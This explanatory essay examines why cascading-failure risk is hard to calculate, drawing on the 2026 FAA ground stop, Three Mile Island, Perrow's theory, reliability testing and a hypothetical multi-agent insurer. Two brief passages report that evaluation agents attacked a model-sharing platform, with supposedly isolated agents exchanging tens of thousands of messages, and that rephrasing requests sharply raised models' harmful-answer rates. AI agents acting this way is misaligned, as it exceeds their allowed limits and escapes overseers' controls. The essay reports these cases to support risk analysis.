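# Why the risk of cascading failure is hard to calculate in tightly coupled systems with probabilistic components

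## What a cascading failure is

A cascading failure, or cascade, is a failure that spreads because the failure of one part of a system makes others more likely to fail. Cascades occur in electricity grids, banks, telephone networks and computer services. They often start with a small fault, such as a tripped power line or one wrong setting, but the damage can extend across a region or a whole industry. People who run, insure or regulate these systems want to know beforehand how likely a cascade of a given size is. Engineers have methods for estimating this probability that work tolerably well in some systems. In others the estimates are unreliable, partly because the parts are tightly coupled and behave probabilistically.

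### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs air traffic control in the United States and directs high-altitude flights from 22 regional centres. The centres receive radar pictures and talk to pilots over a telecommunications network. A former FAA manager quoted in Bohrer and D'Innocenzio's *Inside the FAA's Communication Breakdown* ranks it among the largest in the country. A contractor, L3Harris, operates the network and has spent years converting it from copper wire to optical fibre, site by site. Burke's *L3Harris Technologies* (2026) reports that the FAA has completed 3,700 of these conversions and has 1,500 left.

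One of the sites was a radio communications station in El Dorado, Arkansas. On 21 October 2026, technicians tried and failed to install a new router (a device that passes messages between parts of a network) there. They came back on Friday 13 November. The router again had trouble configuring itself, because the main fibre line had a fault that the technician did not know about. "He ultimately forced it through," the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told a House committee, according to Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026).

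Soon after the technician switched it on, the router began sending connection attempts, which are requests from one machine to open a link with another. According to Bedford, the problem spread along a backup copper line and then across the network. A router installed in Texas a few weeks earlier also malfunctioned, and the FAA found excess traffic at a radar site in Amarillo as well as at El Dorado. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Older equipment on the network could not handle the traffic. Radar feeds and radio links became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres, and the instability spread to several facilities that guide aircraft near airports.

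The FAA halted departures across the country at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. ABC News' *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop* (2026) gives slightly later times, with Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy describing the instability at 3:36 and the formal order going out at 3:54. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air, and all landed safely. L3Harris then blocked traffic from both sites, the network stabilized, and flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, although the FAA cautions that the ground stop did not directly cause every cancellation. It was the third nationwide ground stop in 25 years and the longest since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

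To prevent a repeat, the FAA disabled the broadcast function on the routers where the flood began and, as a precaution, on about 60 similar routers elsewhere. The precaution implies that engineers could not rule out the same flood starting at any of those other sites.

Nobody has reported that AI played any part. The question came up because the FAA had extended SMART, an AI-supported tool for predicting congestion, to all 22 centres only three days before. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) reports that officials and the company that designed the tool denied a connection. Their denial is technically plausible, because SMART makes recommendations for people to consider, and the FAA describes it as a data aggregator that does not feed the air traffic control system. *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026) reports that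 officials also saw no signs of a cyberattack or of a link to a Microsoft outage earlier in the week.

### What investigators have not settled

Everyone involved agrees that a flood of messages overwhelmed the network, but they disagree about which part went wrong. Bedford testified that the preliminary root cause was a bad installation, which he tied to the faulty fibre line (ABC News, *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*, 2026). A day later Duffy told senators that L3Harris had misconfigured the router and so created a "loop of data". ABC News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026) notes that the two explanations differ. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre, and has asked a manufacturer for new software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), whose Juniper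 division made the new device, says that the device is not properly a router, that it "performed exactly as it was configured and did not fail", and that HPE is not the manufacturer L3Harris has asked.

Each of these parties has something to lose, so their statements deserve some caution. They also leave questions unanswered. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, notes that L3Harris has not explained why the flood reached centres across the country or how long it took to trace. On 2 December the Department of Transportation asked its Inspector General to investigate the contractor's pre-deployment testing, installation work and network monitoring, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). L3Harris welcomed the inquiry.

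Nearly three weeks after the event, the people closest to it could not agree on which part had failed. To calculate the risk in October, an analyst would have had to name that part in advance and say how often it fails.

### Coupling, slack and interactive complexity

The ground stop fits the definition of a cascade because each step made the next more likely. A forced installation led to a flood of messages, which overloaded older equipment and made radar and radio links unreliable, so the FAA stopped departures. On Bedford's account, the instability "showed up" in the 17 centres because they all depended on the same network. The centres do not seem to have disrupted one another in turn, so a model that treated them as 17 separate steps in a chain would get the odds badly wrong.

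Two parts are *tightly coupled* when the link between them has so little slack or delay that a disturbance passes from one to the other before anyone can intervene. *Slack* is whatever lets a part absorb a disturbance: spare capacity, spare time, or another way of doing the same job. The network had little slack where it needed it. If the reported rate held steady, between 216,000 and 270,000 connection attempts went out in the 18 minutes from 3:36 to 3:54, while people were still working out what was happening. Technicians can't handle messages one by one at that speed, so someone has to find the source and cut it off. Duffy has criticised L3Harris for being slow to do so.

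Other parts of the system had more slack. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working, so controllers could still track aircraft and speak to pilots, and crews had established procedures for landing in such conditions. The ground stop, which the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* page describes as a precaution, created more slack. With no new departures, controllers had fewer aircraft to handle over unreliable links, though the order also led to a day of cancellations. Whether the event counts as a large failure depends on the measure, since an enormous number of flights were cancelled but no aircraft were lost. Any estimate of "the risk of a large failure" therefore has to specify first how size is measured.

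*Interactive complexity* means that parts affect one another along paths that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. For example, engineers install a backup line so that a fault in the main line will do no harm, but by Bedford's account the failure spread through the backup copper line. He told the committee that neither the FAA nor L3Harris had noticed the underlying design flaw until "three different elements combined exactly at the same time". Judging from his testimony, the three were probably a fault in the main line, a device that could not configure itself properly, and an older line serving as backup. Any one of them could have been present on its own without grounding any aircraft.

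That helps explain why the failure was hard to foresee from experience. The government says that the installation of 68 similar devices had caused no trouble, and L3Harris had converted thousands of sites largely without interruption. This record is decent evidence about installations under ordinary conditions, but weak evidence about one on a faulty fibre line with an old copper backup, because few or none of the earlier jobs may have had that combination. In 2009 a technician from Harris, a forerunner of L3Harris, misconfigured a router, which led to an outage that delayed 820 flights. An analyst who knew of that case could have guessed that one bad router might disrupt air traffic, but would have found it harder to guess that it would stop every departure in the country for more than four hours.

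A system can be tightly coupled without being interactively complex, and vice versa. An assembly line is tightly coupled because a stoppage at one station soon halts the next, but it isn't interactively complex, because anyone on the factory floor can see how the stations connect. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who introduced both terms into the study of accidents, thought the danger came from the combination.

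### Parts that are right most of the time

If HPE's account is correct, the new device followed its settings, and chance had little to do with its behaviour. Many other systems contain *probabilistic components*, parts whose behaviour people can describe only by how often each outcome occurs. A part can be probabilistic in two quite different ways.

A relief valve, which opens when the pressure in a pipe gets too high, is probabilistic because it sometimes fails at random. Suppose it sticks once in every 1,000 times that it should open. Nobody can predict when it will stick, but an engineer can estimate how often it does by testing many valves. Although the rate depends on conditions such as heat, dirt and age, a valve meets a fairly narrow range of conditions, which its maker can specify.

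A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is designed to vary its output. It writes a reply piece by piece, normally drawing each piece at random from a weighted list of candidates. It can therefore answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next, even when nothing is defective. Operators can make the model always take the most likely piece, which removes most of the variation between runs. They still do not know which questions the model will get wrong, so they still have to count errors over a sample of questions.

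The error rate they get from that sample depends heavily on what is in it. For example, a model might get 0.5% of routine insurance claims wrong and 5.5% of unusual ones. If nine claims in ten are routine, its overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5%, or 1%. After a big storm, the share of unusual claims might rise to four in ten. The error rate would then be 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 5.5%, or 2.5%, even though the model hasn't changed. A valve's failure rate can also change with its surroundings, but a model's input can be anything that a person or another machine can put into words, and no maker can list all the possibilities.

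### An insurer with five agents

In this invented example, an insurer handles 10,000 claims a day with a *multi-agent system*, in which several AI agents pass work or messages to one another. An *agent* here is an AI system that uses a language model to plan and take actions in repeated steps. Four agents work in sequence. The first reads the documents and extracts the facts, the second decides whether the policy covers the loss, the third works out the amount, and the fourth writes to the customer and orders the payment. Each is wrong on 1% of claims. A fifth agent checks the result before it goes out, and in tests it caught 90% of errors.

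On an ordinary day, the first agent alone gets about 100 scattered claims wrong, and the insurer can budget for these errors. A cascade could start if a hospital chain changed its forms and the first agent began to read the date of treatment as the date of the policy. The second agent, working from the wrong date, would conclude that the cover had not begun. The third would set the payment at zero, and the fourth would send a refusal. The fifth would pass the file because everything in it was consistent. The coupling is tight because the agents hand work on within seconds and nobody reads the files in between, so thousands of customers could receive wrong refusals before the first complaint arrives.

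The analyst's task is to estimate how likely a large failure of the whole system is. For the insurer, let "large" mean a day on which at least 1,000 wrong decisions get past the checker. The analyst first maps the parts and the links between them, then uses tests or past records to estimate how often each part fails, and combines those estimates into a probability for the whole system. The analyst has to correct that probability for causes that could make several parts fail at once, which is a concern if all five agents run on the same language model. A model of how one part's failure sets off others then gives some idea of how far failures spread, and tests on the working system can check parts of that model. Finally, the analyst has to judge whether the resulting number means anything.

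An attempt to calculate the risk of a cascading failure can fail even when the analyst knows the system, because there are too many combinations to work through or because tiny changes in the inputs greatly change the answer. It can also fail because nobody has good grounds for assigning a probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. In that case, a faster computer or a better method of calculation does not help.

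## Mapping the parts and the links between them

The analyst starts by drawing a box for each part and a line between two boxes wherever one part can change what the other does. Every later step depends on this drawing, because nobody will estimate a failure rate for a missing part or model a failure spreading along a missing link. For the insurer, a first attempt might show five agents in a row with an arrow from each to the next. It would leave out the policy documents that all the agents read, the bank that makes the payments, the staff who change the settings and the customers who write back.

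A missing part is easy to add to a map once someone notices it, but wrong assumptions about the parts already there are harder to spot. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsafe at any AUC* that a system can behave in more ways than people assume. *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, gives an example from the end of the 1991 Gulf War, when a Patriot missile defence system failed to stop a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Its tracking software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew this and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the system for so long. A map that included every part of the system could still have missed this failure if it relied on the same assumption.

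### Three Mile Island

The accident that shaped most later thinking about such maps began shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, probably because water had leaked into an air line that controlled some valves. The same leak had occurred at least twice before. Without that water supply, the steam generators could not carry enough heat away from the reactor, so the reactor's own cooling water grew hotter and its pressure rose. As designed, a relief valve then opened to lower the pressure, and the reactor shut itself down.

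Emergency pumps started within seconds, but two valves that should have been open were closed and blocked their water. Workers had closed the valves for a test two days earlier and may never have reopened them. The relief valve should have closed again 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. More than a third of the cooling water escaped in the first 100 minutes. A light in the control room showed only whether the relief valve was receiving the electrical signal to open, but when it went out, the operators thought the valve had shut.

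The operators then made things worse by following their training. No instrument directly measured the water level around the reactor core, so they relied on the level in a connected tank, the pressurizer, which was rising. Their instructors had taught them never to let that tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency water supply. But the level was rising because steam forming in the reactor was pushing water into the tank, while the core was running dry. More than half of the core melted. The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, ranks the accident as the most serious in US commercial nuclear power history, although the small releases of radioactivity had no detectable effects on health.

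Charles Perrow used the Three Mile Island accident as his model of a *system accident* or *normal accident*, in which several failures interact in a way nobody foresaw. In *Accidents, Normal*, he counts four failures and says that three had happened before and that operators could easily have handled any of them alone. Eight days after the accident, the NRC listed six "human, design and mechanical failures" in *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979). Even in hindsight, the number of failures depends on how finely one divides the system.

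The plant's staff also misunderstood how some of its parts were connected. Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), reports that operators thought radioactive waste was flowing to one tank when the pipes led to another, which overflowed. Scientists on the presidential commission investigating the accident could not read the fine detail on the piping chart. The plant had one or two thousand valves, and staff expected to find one or two in the wrong position at times for no good reason. Even an accurate drawing of the plant as built would therefore not always have shown which pipes were open.

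The record gives some reason to doubt Perrow's conclusion that nobody could have prevented the Three Mile Island accident. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at about 9% of capacity and was not damaged. An engineer at another utility, whom Perrow calls Michelson, wrote a memo describing much the same sequence. It reached the regulator in November 1977 and the reactor's manufacturer the following April. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, argues that the accident was a management failure, readily explained without Perrow's theory.

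Perrow replies that warnings stand out only after an accident. The regulator was receiving about 2,000 event reports a year and had no reasonable system for analysing them. This is a fair defence of the people involved, but Hopkins is partly right, because at least one engineer had identified the path the failure would take before the accident. Perrow's remaining argument is that a plant has far more such paths than its staff can rank, so a correct warning may be filed among hundreds about failures that never happen.

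### Perrow's two axes

Perrow generalised from the accident by placing industries on a chart. One axis runs from loose to tight coupling. The other runs from linear systems, whose parts affect one another in an expected order, to interactively complex ones.

| | Linear | Interactively complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Tightly coupled** | A dam: a break spreads at once, but anyone can understand it | A nuclear plant: failures spread quickly along unexpected paths |
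| **Loosely coupled** | A post office: the steps are familiar and can wait | A university: departments affect one another in odd ways, but there is time to adjust |

Perrow thought that systems both tightly coupled and interactively complex would eventually have accidents, however hard their operators tried. Such systems put contradictory demands on an organisation. When failures spread quickly, someone at the centre who can see the whole system has to respond at once. But when failures interact in strange ways, only the people closest to the equipment can work out what is happening, and they need the freedom to act on it. Perrow doubted that any organisation could be centralised and decentralised at the same time. If an accident in such a system could kill hundreds of people, he wanted society to abandon, shrink or redesign the system.

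Calling an accident "inevitable" does not specify how likely it is. Suppose that each plant has a probability *p* of a system accident in any year, and that plants and years are independent. Over *N* plant-years, the probability of at least one accident is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. A hundred plants running for 30 years make 3,000 plant-years. If *p* is one in a thousand, the probability is about 95%. If *p* is one in a million, it is about 0.3%. Perrow's chart does not give a value for *p*. In 1981 he forecast that the American nuclear industry would have about another sixteen serious accidents or near accidents in five years, but he seems to have reached that figure by projecting a count of past events.

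He also distinguished accidents from catastrophes. After a leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in America over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None killed as many people, because a catastrophe also requires the wrong wind, a crowd nearby and a lack of warning. An analyst therefore needs to map people and weather as well as machinery.

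A map can also have too many links. Before 2000, many people feared that computers unable to handle the new date would set off failures around the world. Repairs prevented much of the trouble, and the failures that occurred stayed isolated. Perrow took this as a sign that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

### What his critics made of it

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids. They called these *high-reliability organisations*. Karl Weick and two co-authors later summarised the habits of such organisations, and *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) lists them for AI readers. These organisations study near misses as well as accidents, resist the first simple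 explanation of an odd event, always keep a few people watching the whole operation, and practise for surprises. They also let anyone raise an alarm and halt work, which partly resolves Perrow's dilemma because authority can move to whoever understands the problem.

It is less clear that these organisations are both interactively complex and tightly coupled, the combination Perrow considered dangerous. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that La Porte and a colleague had described people with "nearly full knowledge" of their technology, which is hard to reconcile with interactive complexity. The carriers were also studied in peacetime, when crews could delay or cancel flights in bad weather. On this reading, the studies show that careful people can safely run fairly simple and loosely coupled systems, which Perrow never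 denied.

Air traffic control is the most awkward of these cases. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, attribute its safety to deliberately loose coupling. Designers divided the sky into sectors, limited how one sector can affect another, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. The centres look nearly separate on a map of the airspace, but the ground stop of November 2026 showed that the telecommunications network joins them closely.

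The political scientist Scott Sagan collected accidents and near misses involving American nuclear weapons to test which of the two schools explained them better. According to Perrow, Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate. Sagan also added reasons for pessimism, such as groups within the military whose interests kept them from learning from accidents. *Machine Failing* describes a false alert from 1979, when data from a training tape entered the warning computers at the same time as a brief circuit failure at a ground station, and the United States began retaliation measures against a nonexistent Soviet attack.

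No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Leveson and colleagues observe that Sagan's near misses could mean the country was lucky or its defences were robust. I think they are right that we can't tell which from the record. Near misses show how often the early safeguards fail, but the probability of a disaster also depends on the last safeguard, which has never failed.

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, raises a more basic problem in *The limits of normal accident theory*. He complains that Perrow's concepts are so ill-defined that it is unclear which accidents the theory covers. Unless coupling and complexity can be measured, nobody can check whether systems in the dangerous corner of the chart really are more dangerous. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow admits that he may have placed some industries on the chart partly from a rough idea of how often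 they had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

Whole industries are also hard to place on the chart. Perrow put assembly lines on the loosely coupled side, but this is right only for lines that keep spare stock between stations. Leveson and colleagues make a similar point about space missions, which Perrow put in the dangerous corner for complex, tightly coupled systems, although spacecraft designers favour conservative, loosely coupled designs.

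Perrow replied that other researchers had since measured both properties in chemical plants and that their results supported him. Wolf's *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) describes a statistical test of this kind. The claim that nobody can measure these properties is therefore too strong, at least for plants that do similar work. Comparing a refinery with a hospital is harder because the two have few measurable features in common. Hopkins remained unconvinced and later wrote in *Issues in safety science* that Perrow's theory fails to explain any real accident, and that nobody can identify actual high-reliability organisations with which to test the rival theory.

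### Two ways to search a design

Leveson and colleagues want analysts to classify particular designs rather than industries. Analysts then need a procedure for examining a design, and the procedure they choose affects which dangers they find.

In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), analysts take the parts one by one and ask how each could fail, what would happen next and what would catch the problem. For the insurer's agents, part of the worksheet might look like this:

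| Part | Possible failure | Effect | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | Reads the treatment date as the policy date | The second agent finds no cover | Very little, because the file is consistent |
| Second agent | Applies a rule from another policy | A valid claim gets a refusal | The checker, if it compares policy numbers |
| Third agent | Misplaces a decimal point | The payment is ten times too large | The checker, or a limit at the bank |
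| Fourth agent | Writes to the wrong customer | Private details leak | The checker, if it compares addresses |
| Fifth agent | Passes a faulty file | The error reaches the customer | Nothing until someone complains |

Teams often score each row of the worksheet from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores, so a failure with scores of 7, 4 and 8 gets 224. This helps them decide what to fix first, but the result is not a probability, and a row with twice the score is not necessarily twice as dangerous. The worksheet is more useful to a risk analyst as a list of failures whose rates could be measured and then combined, for example in a fault tree.

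Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) to find accidents that can happen even when no part fails. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each process, which commands it can give and what information comes back. For every command, they ask whether it would be dangerous to give it, leave it out, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they look for ways each dangerous case could happen.

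Suppose the insurer covers certain hospital treatments only if a doctor has referred the patient. A hospital chain sends 1,200 claims in the morning and, as its contract allows, the referrals at three in the afternoon. The second agent has instructions to decide each claim on the documents in the file, so it refuses all 1,200. The checker confirms that the refusals match the files. To save money, the insurer holds its letters in a queue until six. When the referrals arrive, the first agent adds them to the right files, but no agent is responsible for withdrawing letters from the queue. At six, 1,200 customers with valid claims receive refusals.

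This is a large failure by the insurer's definition, even though every part worked as specified and the hospital met its deadline. The FMEA worksheet has no row for it, because no part failed. Analysts using STPA would ask when the command "send the refusal" would be dangerous. One answer is "after the file has changed", and the drawing would show that no information travels from the files back to the queue. An experienced FMEA team might notice the same gap, but their procedure would not lead them to it.

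STPA identifies dangerous scenarios but not their probabilities, which is a weakness for an analyst who has to produce a number. Once the analyst knows about the late referrals, past records may show how often they occur, but not how many other scenarios everyone has missed. Dulac and colleagues observe that a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone predicting every possible cause of sinking. That is a good argument for safety measures, but to calculate the probability of sinking, the analyst needs either all the causes that matter or a record of similar ships.

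### Maps of AI systems

Researchers were applying Perrow's ideas to AI well before companies began connecting agents built on language models. Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, wrote about "normal AI accidents" in 2018. That year Dietterich drew on the high-reliability studies to argue that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot handle its errors. He cited 15 trials of face recognition by police in South Wales, which produced 234 correct matches and 2,451 false alarms. Staff with time to check every alarm might cope with that, but an officer using the same software while facing someone believed to be armed could not, because that situation has almost no slack.

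Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023), expected algorithms to interact directly as they spread, forming tightly coupled systems whose capacity for harm nobody could predict. They thought a normal accident was only a matter of time. Like Perrow's, their forecast gives no rate, so an insurer cannot use it to judge whether to expect the accident this year or in thirty years.

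*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) provides a more practical way to map links than earlier work. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, published this framework for the country's industry department in August 2026. The framework defines a link as any channel through which one agent affects another, including a file that both can read and change. It sorts deployments into three tiers according to the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

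In the first tier, *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent. The insurer's five agents belong here, and the insurer can list them, inspect their instructions and record their messages. In the second, *federated governance*, several organisations connect their agents under agreed rules. If the insurer joined an exchange with repair garages, it would know which messages the rules allowed, but perhaps not what instructions a garage had given its agent. In the third, *open environments*, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority, and the insurer could not make a complete list of the boxes on the map. An analyst can fill in less of the map from first-hand knowledge at each successive tier, although the tiers do not measure risk.

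A system can leave the first tier without its owner changing anything. Reid and colleagues warn that a company may design a service for human customers and then find that some of them use their own agents. If a policyholder's agent files a claim, reads the refusal and files again with different wording, the insurer has to add a sixth agent to its map, one it does not control. The Gradient Institute's consultations in 2026 suggested that companies still rarely connect agents to one another on purpose. But agents working for different employees can already interact through shared documents, calendars and code, and these links are easy to miss because nobody set out to build them.

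Links can appear between parts that designers meant to keep separate. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

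A map of the intended design would have shown 1,200 agents with no links between them. An analyst using it could have wrongly assumed that the agents behaved independently, and testing single agents more thoroughly would not have exposed the mistake. No one could have checked all 719,400 pairs of agents for links by hand. It would have been more practical to list everything the agents shared and check whether any of it could carry a message.

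## Estimating how often one component fails

Once the analyst has a map, they need a failure rate for every box on it. Engineers usually estimate the rate for a mechanical part by counting failures. If a company tests 2,000 relief valves of the same type monthly for ten years, it runs 240,000 tests. If the valves stick in 240 of them, the estimated rate is one in 1,000, and the usual statistical margin for the true rate is about 0.9 to 1.1 in 1,000. The calculation assumes that the valves are interchangeable and that next year's conditions will resemble those of the past ten years. Both assumptions are often reasonable for valves.

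Engineers can also make a valve thicker than its load requires and test it under extra pressure. If it survives, they expect it to hold under normal pressure, because slightly more pressure usually does only slightly more damage. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software gives no such assurance, because a small change in input can make it fail. For example, a program may handle claims dated 28 February correctly and fail on one dated 29 February.

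Software doesn't wear out either. Its faults are present from the start, and each has no effect until an input triggers it. Butler and Finelli observe in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that in one sense a program has no failure rate, since it is either correct or incorrect. Its failures look random because the triggering inputs arrive at unpredictable times. A software failure rate therefore describes a program in a particular use. The Patriot missile fault, for instance, showed only on long runs. Littlewood and Strigini add that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a rate measured in one environment into a rate for another.

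### The rule of three

A component that has never failed in testing still needs a failure rate, and zero would be rash. Let *p* be the probability of failure in one trial, and suppose that the trials are independent and *p* stays the same. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

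(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so *p*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without failure, is about 3/*n*. This is called the *rule of three*. If the true rate were higher than this bound, *n* trials would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time.

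Suppose the insurer wants to show that its agents make some serious error, such as paying a hundred times the amount due, on fewer than one claim in a million. It needs 3 million claims without such an error. At 10,000 claims a day, that takes 300 days. If the error happens once, the bound for *n* claims rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the insurer needs about 4.7 million claims, or 470 days.

A model update restarts the count, because the clean record comes from the old model. The insurer could apply some of that record to the new model if it had evidence that the new model was no worse. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that a bad fix to ordinary software can do unlimited harm, so engineers must watch the repaired program run for a long time before trusting it.

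The insurer could save time by replaying 3 million old claims in a few days, but it would still need the right answer to each one, and checking answers can take longer than producing them. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 2011 look back at their paper, Littlewood and Strigini write that fast computers have made very long simulated tests practical, so more of the doubt is now about the test equipment and whatever judges the answers. If another language model judges the agents' answers, it may miss the same errors they do.

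### One failure in a billion hours

The best-known dispute about these limits comes from aviation, where a civil airliner is usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate through testing would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one computer.

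Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, but they could rarely afford more than ten copies.

Engineers hoped to shorten the wait with *reliability growth models*, which use the failures found and repaired so far to predict how reliable the program will become. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to below 0.1% over the first six bugs. They extrapolated that the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 repairs, but that finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing tends to find the frequent bugs first, so the remaining ones are rare. In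 one set of large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini also applied *Bayesian* statistics to the problem, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. If the observer starts with no useful opinion and sees a program run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is one half. An observer who wants even odds on a million hours but will test for only a thousand must therefore more or less believe, before the test starts, that the program will run for a million hours without failing.

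A program might well be good enough for the airliner, but nobody could learn that from testing it before the plane flew.

### Evidence from outside the test

The most ambitious alternative is formal proof. Engineers define mathematically what a program should do and prove that it does so for every possible input, so they don't have to wait for a rare input to reveal a fault. Johnson and Butler warn in *Design for Validation* that this is practicable only for systems designed with proof in mind. A proof can also contain mistakes, and it applies to a written description of the program and its surroundings, which may be wrong. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs and good practice supported a different kind of estimate, the probability that a program has no faults at all. If an engineer is justifiably 99% sure that a program has no faults, the chance that it ever fails is at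 most 1%, however long it runs. The insurer could use proof on the code that limits payments, but could hardly write a complete mathematical definition of a correct claims decision.

Experience with similar products provides only limited evidence about a new one. If a company's method has succeeded on all *n* earlier projects, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the probability of success on the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the new product misses its target. Even this estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

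Long operating records are stronger evidence because they come from real use. American telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. Such records show that complex software can be extremely reliable. But they accumulate only after people start to depend on the system, and they may provide little evidence about unusual conditions, as L3Harris found after thousands of mostly uneventful conversions.

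Combining all these sources helps, but Littlewood and Strigini thought the evidence still fell several orders of magnitude short of some real requirements. Other writers have said that Littlewood and Strigini set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, but the two deny this and say the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. The requirements have also grown stricter. The protection system of a British reactor proposed by 2011 had to fail at most once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for a reactor 20 years earlier.

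### Why a language model has no single error rate

The analysis so far assumes *p* is constant. Butler and Finelli remark in a footnote that *p* is even harder to estimate if it varies over time, because testers have to estimate a separate rate for each point in time. One reason a language model's error rate varies is that the mix of inputs changes, as the insurer's claims do after a storm.

The wording of an input can also change the probability of failure, sometimes enormously. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, took 309 harmful requests, had another model rephrase each one 25 times without changing its meaning, and estimated how likely several small models were to comply. One model had about a 5 in a trillion chance of giving a harmful answer to a request about demeaning people for their gender, but one rephrasing raised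 that to 1.5 in 1,000. Insurance claims may be less sensitive to wording than requests a model has learned to refuse, but an analyst can't find out by testing only one phrasing of each claim.

The failure rate also depends on the length of the task. Reid and colleagues note that models can lose track of a task over long contexts and that early errors compound. If an agent had an independent 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step, it would make at least one mistake in about 10% of 100-step tasks. If another company supplies the model, that company can also change the version without the insurer's consent.

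The average error rate on an insurer's ordinary claims is almost irrelevant when a customer is dishonest, because that customer looks for the wording most likely to produce an undeserved payment and can try it repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1-in-1,000 chance of working and nobody blocks the customer, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is about 63%. An error rate also gives a $50 mistake and a $5 million mistake equal weight, which matters when a few huge losses make up most of the total.

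### Running the same task again

Researchers have recently begun to give agents the same task several times and measure how often every run succeeds. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate a desktop computer. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) covers long chains of requests to other software, where each request depends on earlier ones, and *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) covers programming in unfamiliar code.

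| Test | Runs per task | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 agent, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | 10 | about 78% | about 36% |
| 19 models, *APIFlow-Bench* | 5 | 85.4–92.3% | 42.2–86.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* | 5 | 36 tasks | 15 tasks |
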